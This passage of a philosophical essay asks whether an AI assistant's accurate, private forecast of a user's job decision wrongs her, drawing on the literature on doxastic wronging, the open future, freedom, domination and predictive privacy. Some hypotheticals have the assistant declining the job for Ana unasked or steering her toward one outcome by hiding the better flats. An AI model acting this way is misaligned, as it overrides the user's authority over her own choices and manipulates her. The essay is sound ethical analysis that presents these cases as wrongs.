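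Enoch and Spectre conclude that a belief wrongs someone only through something else that wrongs them. The spouse may owe it to their partner to hear them out, or to look for another explanation before reaching a conclusion. They explain what Marušić and White say about taking someone's word in a similar way, suggesting that Carla's duty may partly be to stop looking for further evidence once Ben has spoken. They add that in many supposed cases of doxastic wronging, nobody has said anything that could be believed, and this is true of Ana's case.

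Ben may also be objecting partly to a mistake in Carla's reasoning. Enoch and Spectre point out that a statistic about a group does not show that a particular member is typical of it. Carla knows a lot about Ben that the relapse rate leaves out, so her 60% may be a poor estimate for him. An accurate forecast fitted to the individual avoids this mistake, so better prediction removes one reason to object and leaves only the moral complaint.

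Quanbeck defends the idea of doxastic wronging by arguing that beliefs can themselves wrong people but well-founded probability estimates cannot. Someone who believes a thing has settled the question, whereas someone who thinks it 80% likely can keep an open mind. Beliefs also support blame in a way that probabilities do not. In an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak, someone's phone disappears from a room that contained only Jake and Barbara. If men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, Jake is probably the thief, but it would be wrong to blame him on that basis. If a witness who is right 90% of the time said Jake took it, that could justify blaming him, even though the probability of his guilt would be slightly lower.

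If Quanbeck is right, the assistant's 93% estimate is the kind of attitude that cannot wrong Ana, as long as it matches the evidence. The assistant might come closer to closing the question if it stopped revising its estimate. Suppose Ana spent Thursday evening reading about schools and choirs in the new city, and the assistant kept its estimate at 93%. She could complain that it had written her off, but its forecast would also have stopped tracking the evidence.

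Anyone who still objects to the 93% has to say that assigning someone a probability can wrong them even when it is well founded. But then the assistant would also have wronged Ana by moving from the 70% that applies to people in her position to the 93% that fits her, and it could have avoided this only by ignoring a calendar she had let it read. Ana's sister would wrong her too, whenever she noticed something that made her more certain of what Ana would do. That is a lot to accept when duties to ask, to listen and to keep looking can mostly explain the objection.

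### Whether a machine can take a stance

Basu and Schroeder consider the objection that a belief can no more wrong someone than a tornado can. A tornado that destroys only one house on a street may leave the owner feeling singled out, but it hasn't wronged the owner, because it has no control over its path. They answer that people do have enough control over their beliefs, since they respond to many considerations besides the evidence. An AI system differs from a tornado because developers can make it require more evidence before it reports something damaging about a person. But it doesn't follow that the system owes anyone regard, or that it has failed to give it.

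Strawson's participant stance consists of attitudes such as gratitude and resentment, within relationships in which people expect things of each other. If the assistant has no such attitudes, it cannot take this stance toward Ana, but it would not therefore be taking the objective stance toward everyone. The objective stance is insulting because a person who takes it withholds a kind of regard that they could have given. The assistant would have no such regard to withhold, just as a thermometer has none to withhold from a patient. If merely lacking these attitudes were disrespectful, the assistant would disrespect Ana just as much by sorting her mail.

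One part of the participant stance might still apply to what an assistant does. Marušić and White distinguish between answering someone's reasons and treating the fact that they have those reasons as information. Suppose Ana tells the assistant that the new job is closer to what she trained for. It could discuss whether that is true and how much it matters. It could also lower its estimate to 88%, because people who say such things are slightly more likely to go. If it only ever adjusted its estimate while producing sympathetic replies, the conversation would be the pretense of reasoning that Strawson described. But this would be a fault in how the assistant treats her, and the assistant could avoid it while still making the forecast.

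The people who use or build the system might instead be the ones who do wrong. When Carla consults a table of relapse rates, any disrespect to Ben is hers. Similarly, if Ana's sister asked the assistant what Ana was going to do because she could not be bothered to ask Ana, Ana could fairly resent her. The engineers who built the assistant have probably never heard of Ana and have no beliefs about her decision. They did choose to build something that forecasts its users' decisions, and that choice could be disrespectful if their aim was to save people from having to ask users what they want. But designing a product is an action, and whether this one is disrespectful depends on its purpose. The same model could help an assistant have the right documents ready whichever way Ana decides.

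### A friend's forecast

Suppose that Ana's oldest friend also thinks there is a 93% chance that she will decline, and is as reliable as the assistant. According to the accounts that put the most weight on relationships, the friend is more likely than the assistant to wrong her by predicting this. Basu draws on the philosopher Sarah Stroud, who argues that friends owe each other a favorable reading of the evidence, and on Marušić, who thinks that those close to us should believe we will succeed against the odds. The assistant is not Ana's friend, so it can't wrong her in this way. Yet many people would probably mind the friend's forecast less than the assistant's.

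One reason is that the friend's forecast is only a small part of how the friend relates to Ana. The friend can argue with her about the job, be delighted or upset by her decision, and admit to having been wrong about her. Strawson's remark about the people we cannot reason with concerned a wholly objective attitude, and a friend who privately expects Ana to stay is far from having that attitude. Ana may even welcome being predictable to such a friend when her predictability comes from acting in character.

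The friend could still wrong her by using the forecast to dismiss what she says. If Ana said on Thursday that she had decided to go, and the friend replied that she would change her mind by Friday because she always does, Ana would have good reason to be angry, even if the friend was right. If the assistant heard the same announcement and silently lowered its estimate to 60%, she would have no comparable reason for anger, because it would have taken her words into account and not dismissed her to her face.

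## The case that prediction closes an open future

If Ana found out about the 93%, she might say the assistant had treated her future as closed while she still thought it was open. The phrase "open future" comes from a debate about how to bring up children. In 1980, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that every child has a right to an open future. Other writers have made similar claims about cloning and data.

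### Options held in trust

Feinberg derived the child's right from the rights of adults, as Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*. Adults may choose their own religion and work. A small child cannot yet make these choices, but other people can take them away in advance. In Feinberg's example, anyone who cut off a two-month-old baby's legs would violate the baby's right to walk down a public street, even though the baby cannot walk yet. Feinberg called such rights "rights-in-trust" because adults have to protect them until the child is old enough to exercise them. If the adults fail, someone else will have already made the important choices by the time the child grows up.

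Feinberg was unclear about how much the right protects. In some passages he wanted children to reach adulthood with as many options as possible, and in others he objected only to closing certain key options. Millum argues that Feinberg's reasoning supports only the first, more demanding version, which is implausible, and that the example of the legs is misleading. Maiming a baby is wrong whatever its future, and it also takes away the baby's capacity to walk, not just some of the places it might walk to. In a separate paper, *No right to an open future*, Millum concludes that the justified claims people make in the name of this right rest on the child's interests or on other, less controversial rights.

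Ana is an adult and doesn't need a trustee, but she too can lose an option before she has chosen. The employer who gives her job to the runner-up on Wednesday closes an option in this way, but the silent assistant does not.

### A life someone has already lived

A clone made from an adult's cell would be that adult's identical twin, born decades later. In a 1974 essay that The Personalist Project's *Cloning and the right to ignorance* quotes at length, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that creating such a twin would be a crime. The clone could look at the earlier twin to see how a person with those genes turns out, which ordinary identical twins can't do because they begin life together. Jonas thought that the clone would know, or seem to know, "altogether too much about himself", and that everyone else would seem to know the clone too well.

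The bioethicist Leon Kass imagines a couple who clone the pianist Arthur Rubinstein. They would surely sit the child at a piano early, and the child would grow up in the shadow of a finished career. Jonas believed that people become who they are partly by trying to answer the question "who am I?", so they need to start without the answer. He called this a right to ignorance. He did not think that genes fix a person's life, but he thought it was enough that the clone and the parents believed something of the kind, because the belief would shape how they all behaved.

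Brock, in *Cloning Human Beings*, replies that a false belief of this kind cannot violate the clone's right. Suppose you buy a car exactly like your neighbor's and drive it down the street. The neighbor thinks you have stolen theirs and cancels their plans for the day. They have lost a day's driving, just as if you had taken the car, but you have not violated their property rights. Similarly, a clone who wrongly believes that their life is already settled may be miserable, but they still have all their options. Brock accepts that this misery would be a strong moral reason against cloning if experience showed it was typical, severe and unavoidable, but doubts that an earlier twin restricts anyone's freedom. Younger children grow up in the same home as older siblings, and they sometimes benefit from seeing the older ones' mistakes.

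Brock's reply applies less well to Ana, because it depends on the clone being mistaken. A genome is a poor guide to whether someone will take a job in another city. Brown University's *Would cloning necessarily undermine human potential and sense of self?* (2002) reports that Brock made this point again in the journal *Science*, arguing that clones would differ in their character and decisions. The assistant's forecast is about one of Ana's decisions and is accurate, so if she saw it and concluded that she would very probably decline, she would not be mistaken.

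She would be mistaken to conclude that she could not accept, or that her thinking this week made no difference. That is the fatalism Mill warned against, and Brock's reply answers it. But the reply still leaves her with a well-founded belief about herself that she might prefer not to have. Jonas could say that her situation is worse than the clone's, because she can't get rid of the belief by learning some genetics, as the clone could.

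Jonas's argument still does not apply to the secret forecast, because Ana has not seen it and nobody treats her differently. It would start to apply if her sister saw the number and stopped asking about the job because she thought she knew the answer. Ana would then live with the sort of expectation Jonas described, even if she never learned where it came from.

Ana's claim to respect does not depend on people being too complicated to predict, or on the assistant's 7% chance of being wrong. Kamm (2012) makes a similar point about cloning in *Cloning and Harm to Offspring*. Kamm agrees that clones would not be exactly alike but thinks this reassurance is misplaced, because we should respect people for being self-conscious, able to respond to reasons and irreplaceable to themselves. All of this would be true even if clones were exactly alike.

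### Three meanings of "open"

Feinberg wanted children to have real options, meaning several things they could actually do if they chose to, while Jonas wanted people not to know how their lives would turn out. People also call a future open if it is undetermined, meaning that nothing yet settles what will happen.

A future can be open in one of these ways and closed in another. If a lottery draw is truly random, its result is undetermined and unknown, but the ticket holders have no options that affect who wins. Someone who orders the fish every week knows what they will eat tonight but could still choose anything on the menu. Brock's reply to Jonas relies on this kind of distinction between the clone's right, which concerns options, and the clone's distress, which comes from what the clone believes about the future.

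The secret forecast leaves Ana's future as open as before in all three ways. It does not settle her choice, remove either option or give her any information about what she will do.

If the assistant tells her the number, it removes some ignorance that several writers think is worth having. Kass, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2010), calls such ignorance "a source of hope to the miserable, a spur to the talented". Crooked Timber's *Cloning (3)* (2003), a blog post replying to arguments against cloning, accepts that not knowing one's future has value even if determinism is true. So a person could reasonably mind being told a forecast without believing that it took away any freedom.

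Not knowing can also be an option. Millum notes that people often cite the child's right to an open future in debates about testing children for genetic diseases that appear in adulthood. If parents order such a test and tell the child the result, the child never gets to decide whether to know. An assistant that told Ana the 93% without asking would take the same decision away from her, though with much less at stake.

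### The future tense and the incomputable self

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) contains the best-known claim that companies are closing people's futures by collecting data. Zuboff defends a "right to the future tense", which is roughly a person's right to imagine a future, commit to it and bring it about. Someone who keeps a promise, for example, makes part of the future predictable by their own will. Zuboff argues that companies that sell predictions of behavior have found another way to make the future predictable, by steering people toward the predicted behavior.

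Zuboff's right therefore protects real options and people's ability to choose among them for themselves. A forecast that nobody uses does not infringe it. Zuboff could answer that unused forecasts are rare, because a company that profits from certainty has a motive to create it. If the assistant's maker earned more for accurate forecasts, it could make Ana's refusal more likely by showing her only the dampest flats in the new city. This is a good reason to watch how companies make money from forecasts. But Ana's complaint would be that the assistant had hidden the better flats from her, and that complaint would be just as strong if the company had steered her without predicting anything.

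In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt gives a deeper reason to think that data cannot capture a person's future. She uses the psychologist George Herbert Mead's distinction between the "I" and the "me". When Ana thinks of herself as someone who always stays put, she is describing a "me" built partly from what her family says about her. The "I" is the Ana doing the describing, and she can't capture it because whatever she describes becomes another "me". Hildebrandt adds that we form our sense of ourselves by imagining how others see us while they try to guess how we see them, so there is never a final result to write down.

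Hildebrandt argues that a life can be turned into data in several ways, each giving a different picture of the person, and that people develop their agency by finding their way among these pictures. For Hildebrandt, the self is therefore open in the sense of being undetermined, not in the sense of having a small core that computers can't reach. This openness is compatible with accurate forecasts. The assistant, like Ana's sister, can be right that Ana will decline without having captured what it is like to be her. Hildebrandt also points out that no algorithm can train on data from the future. That is a good reason to expect errors, but it applies to every forecaster and does not prevent a high rate of success.

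Hildebrandt's practical worry is that companies will rebuild people's surroundings around such inferences. Suppose Ana's assistant, her bank and every job site she visits all treat her as a person who stays. She would have fewer chances to become anyone else. Hildebrandt argues that this harm can occur whether or not the inferences are correct, because companies believe them and change people's surroundings accordingly. If so, accuracy would be no excuse, but the harm would occur only if companies acted on their inferences. Hildebrandt therefore does not reject machine learning, but wants the people it affects to be able to help design it and contest its results.

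### Whether a predicted future is still open

Esposito, Hofmann and Coloni (2024) take a sociological approach in *Can a Predicted Future Still Be an Open Future?* They use "open future" to mean a future that is undetermined because it depends on what people have yet to decide, an idea they trace to the second half of the eighteenth century. Aristotle had observed that nobody can say today whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow, but he treated the outcome as something people did not know yet. Modern decision-makers, by contrast, have to ask whether to risk starting the battle.

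Esposito and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. The "present future" is what people now expect, such as a 93% chance that Ana will decline. The "future present" is what happens when Friday comes, which will be a yes or a no. On their account, ordinary probabilities describe only the present future, because they measure how much an observer knows today, so they leave the future itself open. They think machine learning is different because it is meant to predict the future present of a particular individual, much as oracles once did. This contrast seems too sharp for Ana's case, because the assistant's 93% is fitted to her but is still an estimate based on the information the assistant has on Tuesday.

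Even so, they conclude that a future predicted by algorithms can remain open, using cancer treatment as an example. Some genetic markers indicate that a certain drug is likely to work if doctors give it, but not how the patient's disease will develop. The prediction is about what someone can make happen, and knowing about the marker gives the patient a better chance. Esposito and colleagues contrast this with Elias Canetti's play *The Numbered*, in which each character's name is the age at which they will die, and knowing it doesn't help them.

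Cancer is a favorable example because the patient and the doctor want to change the future in the same way. Ana's employer could also act on a prediction. If the employer hired the runner-up, the outcome would still have depended on somebody's decision, so the future would have been open in Esposito and colleagues' sense. But the employer would have made that decision, and Ana cares about her future being open to her.

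### Counting options

Economists have tried to define exactly when one set of options gives a person more freedom than another. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that only one way of ranking option sets satisfies three plausible conditions. Ryan (2012) sets out the full theorem in *Freedom of Opportunity*. A ≽ B means that A offers at least as much freedom as B. This relation is assumed to be transitive, and every set is assumed to offer at least as much freedom as itself. The three conditions are as follows.

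1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them gives any choice. In symbols, {x} ~ {y}.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone, so {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change their ranking. If z is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}.

It follows that A ≽ B exactly when A contains at least as many options as B. Ana's choice between going and staying, set beside a choice between fish and pasta, shows why. By the first condition, {go} ~ {fish}. Adding "stay" to both gives {go, stay} ~ {fish, stay}. The first condition also gives {stay} ~ {pasta}, and adding "fish" to both gives {fish, stay} ~ {fish, pasta}. So Ana has exactly as much freedom in choosing where to live as in choosing her dinner. The same steps work for larger sets of equal size, and the second condition means that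 a larger set always ranks higher than a smaller one.

On this ranking, the secret forecast doesn't affect Ana's freedom, because she has two options both before and after it. The employer who withdraws the offer does reduce her freedom, by leaving her with only one option.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle", and the comparison with dinner shows why. Ryan surveys several refinements that economists have since proposed. One counts groups of similar options, so a choice between two desks in the same office adds nothing to Ana's freedom. Another measures the range of the options, so a job halfway between two others in every respect adds nothing either. None of these refinements helps the critic of the silent assistant, because the forecast does not change which options are on the list or how they differ.

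A greater challenge is the view that options are valuable only as a way of getting what one wants. On a simple version of that view, one set of options is at least as good as another if it contains one of the best options from the two sets combined. If Ana prefers to stay, then {stay} is as good as {go, stay}, and the employer who withdrew the offer did not make her worse off.

But this assumes that Ana's preferences are already settled, when she is still working them out. Ryan describes approaches that allow for several preferences a person might have. Suppose one set of options offers more freedom than another if it is at least as good according to every one of those preferences and better according to at least one. Then {go, stay} offers more freedom than {stay} as long as Ana might come to prefer going.

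Someone who values options only for their results should think that acting on a forecast becomes almost harmless as forecasts improve. Suppose there is a 7% chance that Ana will come to prefer the job, and that losing it would then cost her the equivalent of €10,000. Her expected loss when the employer withdraws the offer is 0.07 × €10,000, or €700. If the forecast were 99.9% accurate, her expected loss would be only €10. Someone who values having the choice will think that Ana loses half her options at either level of accuracy.

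Options can also be harder or easier to take up. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) summarizes Côté's argument that measures of freedom should reflect this, since weakness of will can put an option partly out of reach. If Ana dreads leaving so much that she can barely bring herself to accept, she has less freedom than the count of two suggests. But the assistant's estimate doesn't measure this difficulty, because an option that Ana is unlikely to choose may still be easy to take up. For example, she would almost certainly return a wallet she found, even though she could easily keep it.

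### Making up one's own mind

Suppose the assistant, relying on its 93% figure, declines the job for Ana on Wednesday, and the employer agrees to restore the offer if she writes by Friday. She can still end up in either city, so she has as many options as before. Yet she has good reason to be furious, because the assistant answered for her while she was still deciding.

Ana has not declined until she says so, even if the forecast that she will is 99.9% certain and turns out to be correct. This follows the reasoning in an example Millum gives when criticizing Feinberg. Bailu asks to borrow Amitabh's pen. He refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow, but today he says yes, so she may take it. His permission depends on what he decides now.

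Some writers on the measurement of freedom have tried to account for how people choose, as well as what they can choose from. Bavetta and Guala (2003), in *Autonomy-Freedom and Deliberation*, propose measuring the range of autonomous choices available to a person, rather than the range of opportunities, as earlier measures did. *Measuring Autonomy Freedom* (2012) locates the value of choice in the process of choosing, and presents this as a solution to the problems with counting options. Silva-Leander (2011), in *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom*, draws a similar idea from Kant. The economist Amartya Sen wanted to assess people's freedom by their opportunities, but Silva-Leander observes that more than three decades later, nobody had measured the full set of opportunities a person has.

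On these views, two people with the same options can differ in freedom. Ana may weigh her sister's baby against the work she trained for, while someone else with the same offer simply does what their parents have always told them to do. These views make freedom difficult to measure, because how people reach their decisions is much harder to observe than which options they have.

These views also explain how a disclosed forecast could harm Ana even if it removed no options. She might read the number on Tuesday, decide there was no point in thinking further, and send her refusal that evening. She would have had two options throughout, and the forecast would have been right, but she would have given up the decision with three days left to make it. Only experiments can show how often people react this way.

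## The case that the harm lies in the predictor's power

Ana's employer can withdraw the job offer at any time before she answers. Even if it never does, she depends on its restraint all week. On one influential view, this dependence already makes her less free, and a forecast of her choice could make her more dependent.

### Domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit developed this view in *Republicanism* (1997). For Pettit, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to respect the interests and opinions of the person affected. The standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master never gives orders, so nobody interferes with the slave, but the slave has good reason to flatter the master and has to hope he stays kind. A law, by contrast,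 can interfere with people without dominating them, as long as they share control over those who make and enforce it.

Forecasts might matter to Pettit's argument, though he was not writing about them. Ana's landlord would like to raise her rent but has held back because she might leave. If he learns that there is a 93% chance she will turn down a job in another city, he can raise it with little risk. He may be too decent ever to do so, but she would then depend on his decency alone, because his uncertainty about whether she would leave would no longer protect her.

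Foreseeing Ana's choices adds to someone's power over her when they can already act on her and uncertainty about what she would do was part of what held them back. A stranger on another continent who could predict everything she did, but had no way of affecting her, would not dominate her. In some contests, such as rock, paper, scissors, foresight is the whole advantage. Both players have the same moves, but a player who can foresee the other's will win every round.

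The argument from power applies less clearly to the assistant than to the landlord. The assistant handles Ana's mail, so it could hide the employer's letter or answer it for her without forecasting anything. If the assistant or its maker dominates her, it does so mainly through that access, which continues after the 93% forecast is gone on Friday. The argument is stronger against people who bargain with Ana, because they gain when she loses.

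### A seller who knows each buyer's limit

A pricing example shows how much an accurate forecast can be worth to one side of a bargain. A single seller offers a good that costs nothing to make, and the amounts buyers think it is worth are spread evenly between €0 and €100.

If the seller knows only the spread and charges everyone p, a share (100 − p)/100 of people will buy. The seller's average revenue per person is p(100 − p)/100, which is highest at p = 50, when half of the people buy. These buyers value the good at €75 on average, so their average gain is €25, or €12.50 per person when non-buyers are included.

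A seller who can predict the most that each person would pay will charge each of them that amount. Everyone now buys, including the half who were priced out at €50. But they all pay exactly what the good is worth to them, so their surplus is zero. The seller's average revenue per person doubles from €25 to €50. Half of the increase comes from new customers and half from the surplus that existing buyers used to keep.

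Less precise forecasts can benefit buyers overall. If the seller can tell only whether someone's limit is above or below €50, the most profitable prices are €50 for the upper group and €25 for the lower one. The upper group pays what it paid before, and some people in the lower group can now afford the good. If the seller can sort people into n equal bands, the average buyer surplus is (50n − 37.5)/n².

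| What the seller can predict | Share of people who buy | Average revenue | Average buyer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall spread | 50% | €25.00 | €12.50 |
| Which half a buyer is in | 75% | €31.25 | €15.63 |
| Which quarter | 87.5% | €39.06 | €10.16 |
| Which tenth | 95% | €45.25 | €4.63 |
| The exact limit | 100% | €50.00 | €0 |

With three bands, buyers' average gain is back to €12.50, and each further improvement in the forecast reduces it. Once the forecast is perfect, a person who values the good at €80 pays €80 for something that used to cost €50. The seller tells no lies and exploits no weakness, and everyone who buys does so willingly, so this is a real harm from accurate prediction without manipulation. Someone who cares only about the total value produced should still welcome the change, because the total rises from €37.50 to €50 per person.

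The harm comes from the prices. If the seller knew everyone's limit and still charged €50, buyers would keep their surplus, though Pettit could add that they would keep it only as long as the seller chose. The seller's power also depends on having no rival. If a second seller offered the same good and knew the same limits, the two would undercut each other until the price was close to zero, and the forecasts would be worthless to both.

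Ana could be in the same position as these buyers. An employer who knew the lowest salary she would accept could offer exactly that. She could still accept or refuse, but the employer would get all the benefit of her moving.

### Véliz on predictions as exercises of power

Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* (2026) is the best-known recent version of the argument from power. It compares AI companies to ancient oracles and astrologers. According to its publisher, Penguin Random House, the book argues that the main promise of prediction is "domination over others", not knowledge of the future.

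Véliz starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them, as when an official marries a couple by pronouncing them married. In *The best books on Prophecy*, an interview with Warburton, Véliz says that predictions sound like descriptions but are closer to veiled commands. Someone who announces that there will soon be no jobs for computer scientists is implicitly telling students to choose another subject. In *Prophecy*, a podcast conversation about the book, Véliz and Green (2026) discuss technology executives who predict that everyone will use AI for everything. Véliz points out that these executives have AI to sell, and that people who believe them will make the prediction true.

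This account fits public announcements much better than it fits the assistant's 93%, which can't act as a command because nobody hears it. The main example about individuals in Véliz (2026), *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news*, concerns forecasts that companies act on. One company's algorithm rates a job applicant unemployable. Other companies use much the same algorithm, or train theirs on much the same data, so they reject him too. The first company can then cite his unemployment as proof that its algorithm was right, though nobody will ever know whether he would have been good at the work. Véliz compares such prophecies to perfect crimes because they leave no sign of error.

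Because the companies share an algorithm, one bad rating can keep the applicant from being hired by any of them. If 20 employers judged him independently, and each had a 20% chance of hiring him, he would have about a 99% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99). The example also mixes up two predictions. The prediction that he would not find a job came true, but the companies needed to know whether he would do a job well, and they have no evidence about that. If he was good, an algorithm that accurately predicted his job performance would have got him hired.

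Véliz's charge that prediction treats people as "inert objects" recalls Strawson's objective stance, but Véliz ties it closely to power. Pennington (2022), in *In case of AI vs free will*, quotes an earlier essay in which Véliz says that people lose the opportunity to defy a prediction if others decide what their future will be "and treat them accordingly". The treatment matters because the silent assistant leaves Ana free to defy its 93% prediction, while the employer who acts on the number does not.

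Véliz sees successful prediction of people as a warning sign in itself. In another podcast, *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja 2026), she remarks that an effective way to predict where someone will be tomorrow is to put them in jail. She thinks that if we could know exactly what we would be doing in a year, we would be living in a police state. But an honest character like Ana's also makes a person predictable. If a company suddenly gets better at predicting its customers, that may be a good reason to check whether it is steering them, but it does not prove that it is.

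Véliz concludes that nobody should make predictions about individuals when deciding who gets a job or a grant, and especially not in the justice system. She accepts forecasts about whole populations, such as those public health depends on.

### Whether a prediction can be a fact

In *Prophecy*, Véliz also holds that facts belong to the past and present, so no statement about the future can be a fact. Martin Cohen objects in his review of the book, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (The Philosopher, 2026), that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow and that the sun will rise in the east, barring some radical change to the solar system.

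The sum is a special case, because it would be true whatever happened. The dispute about ordinary events goes back to Aristotle's example of a sea battle, and the philosopher John MacFarlane lists several classic answers. One is that either "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" or its denial is already true, depending on what actually happens. Another is that neither is true or false yet. Véliz needs something like the second answer, at least for human choices.

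The argument about power does not depend on whether there is already a truth on Tuesday about what Ana will decide. If it is already true that she will decline, the employer who replaces her on Wednesday still takes the decision away from her. If there is no truth about it yet, the 93% can still be a good estimate, and anyone can check whether the assistant's forecasts are calibrated.

Véliz's more practical point is that people cannot contest predictions. The talk *Beware the Power of Prediction* notes that when a bank rejects a loan application because the applicant fails a stated requirement, the reason is verifiable, so the applicant can show if the bank has made a mistake. An applicant rejected because of a forecast has no comparable way to prove it wrong.

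### Four problems with predictions

In *The Prediction Society*, the legal scholars Matsumi and Solove (2025) develop this point into a general account of why the law should treat predictions differently from other inferences. They identify four problems: fossilization, unfalsifiability, preemptive intervention and self-fulfilling prophecy. Some of these seem to be problems with inaccurate forecasts, which raises the question of how much of each remains when the forecast is accurate.

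Fossilization occurs when algorithms learn patterns from the past and carry them into the future. Accuracy removes part of this problem, since an assistant that failed to notice Ana had grown tired of staying put would be wrong about her. But lenders might correctly predict that people from a poor district are more likely to default, and refuse them loans. Without loans, these people can't start the businesses that might have made them richer, so next year's forecast will be just as accurate.

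A rejected loan applicant cannot disprove the prediction that led to the rejection. If a lender refuses 1,000 people who each have a 93% chance of default, and its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, about 70 of them would have repaid, but none of those 70 can prove it in advance. Better forecasts would make this group smaller but would not help anyone still in it to make their case.

Intervening before a predicted act prevents anyone from checking whether the forecast was right. If the employer hires the runner-up on Wednesday, nobody learns what Ana would have said on Friday. This problem remains in full, and it also makes claims of accuracy hard to trust. The lender could get around it by granting loans to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and counting how many repay, but an employer with one vacancy can't run a similar test.

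A self-fulfilling prophecy brings about what it predicts, as in Véliz's hiring example. Its accuracy is no defense, because it may be accurate as a result of its own effects. King and Mertens (2023) discuss such prophecies as a problem with true predictions.

Only unfalsifiability applies to a forecast that nobody announces or uses, and Ana doesn't need to challenge a forecast that affects nothing. Most of the remedies Matsumi and Solove propose also concern the use of predictions. Hildebrandt, who reviewed a draft of their article for Jotwell, reports that they want scientific testing of predictive systems, a way for people to escape the consequences of predictions nobody can verify, and an expiry date for predictions. The assistant meets the expiry requirement by deleting its estimate on Friday.

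### Power over a whole population

The predictor's power extends beyond Ana. The assistant could not predict her behavior without data about many other people, and whoever holds that data can make forecasts about almost anyone. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) uses Facebook as an example. If even a small percentage of its more than two billion users state their sexual orientation, the company has millions of examples to train a model on. It could then estimate the orientation of everyone else, including people who have deliberately kept it to themselves.

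Mühlhoff proposes a new kind of privacy to deal with this, which he calls predictive privacy. Someone violates it by predicting personal information about a person without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could result in unequal treatment. He says accuracy does not excuse this. A model can show that a certain share of smokers develop cancer, but he thinks treating Alice, a smoker, as someone who will is a further step, a kind of bet. He calls this the prediction gap.

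Someone who says that Alice has a 15% risk has not obviously made that bet. They make it when they act as though she were certain to fall ill, or perhaps when they charge her more for insurance. Because Mühlhoff's definition includes the word "could", the assistant may violate Ana's predictive privacy if she doesn't know it is estimating her choice and the number could reach an employer, even if nobody ever treats her differently. As with Pettit's kindly master, the complaint is about what might happen. According to a talk summary from TU Wien (2023), Mühlhoff goes further and argues that merely possessing a trained model is already an enormous concentration of informational power.

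Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, also worry about power but deny that an inference can be wrong in itself. They argue that someone who has legitimately learned certain things about a person does nothing wrong by drawing conclusions from them. They accept that it is easier to prevent the use of a predictive model than to prevent a thought. But they think that if a model's inferences were fundamentally objectionable, it would also be at least somewhat wrong for people to make the same inferences, and it isn't. On this view, the assistant does nothing wrong by calculating 93% from a calendar Ana gave it.

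Benn and Lazar also doubt that asking for each person's consent would solve the problem. A model might need data from only 20% of people to make reliable predictions about the rest. If that many agree to tracking, the others gain almost nothing by refusing, because the company can infer the same things from the little data they can't avoid sharing. Their only real alternative is to stop using the service. Since many people need the internet for their work and private lives, Benn and Lazar think that consent under these conditions does not justify much.

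They themselves object to the arrangement as a whole. Adapting a phrase from the legal scholar Julie Cohen, they say that a few companies control the "means of prediction". One person's data is nearly worthless, but many people's data combined produces wealth, knowledge and power, and the companies decide how to use them. When governments wanted location data during the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, executives at Apple and Google, rather than elected officials, decided how to balance privacy against public health.

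Benn and Lazar also give an argument about individuals that is close to Pettit's. It would be wrong to cut off some of a sleeping person's hair to benefit others, even if the person never found out, because people have authority over their own bodies. They think people have similar authority to withdraw from observation. Someone who could observe nearly all of another person's life at will would violate that authority even if they never looked. They mention Uber's God View, a display of the location of everyone using the service, which the company's founder would turn on as a party trick.

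If a company could combine Ana's mail, calendar, phone and doorbell camera into a full picture of her life, she would have this complaint whether or not the company predicted anything. But predicting her behavior is one of the uses that make such a picture valuable, so it is one reason companies try to build it.

Benn and Lazar conclude that the underlying problem is the legitimacy of this kind of power. Rubel, Castro and Pham's *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* describes Pettit's account of what makes a government's power legitimate. Citizens should have equal access to a system of influence over the government, and when a decision goes against them they should be able to think of it as just tough luck. A buyer who pays €80 for the good in the pricing example might accept the price as tough luck if voters had debated personalized prices and allowed them, but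 has no reason to see it that way if the seller alone made the rule.

### Punishing people in advance

Governments can also pre-empt people's choices, most seriously by punishing someone for a crime they have not yet committed. The philosopher Christopher New argued in *Time and Punishment* (1992) that this could be justified in principle. He imagines a driver who is going to speed when and where the police will not be able to catch him afterwards. An officer who knows this beyond reasonable doubt fines him beforehand. New thought that people object to this mainly because we can rarely be so sure of what someone will do. If he is right, better forecasts weaken the objection.

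Saul Smilansky replied in *The Time to Punish* (1994) that the driver is innocent until he speeds and can still decide not to, and that respecting him as a moral agent means leaving him that chance. For Smilansky, this matters more than whether the prediction is certain. For the same reason, Ana has not declined the job until she says so, however good the forecast. In a later paper, Smilansky argued that compatibilists, who think people can be free even if earlier causes determine what they do, cannot easily explain what is wrong with punishing in advance. They could answer that punishment is a response to something a person has done, and the driver has not done anything yet.

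Solove agrees with Smilansky. In a TeachPrivacy blog essay on the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for future murders, he quotes his and Matsumi's view that this would be unfair even if the predictions were far more accurate than a criminal trial. He sees a similar problem in *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), where a judge sentencing a convicted man considered an algorithm's estimate that the man was likely to reoffend. The man argued that his sentence was not individualized because the estimate was based on other people's records. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge because the judge had made the final decision. The case is less extreme than the film because the man had committed a crime, but Solove thinks the forecast added to his punishment.

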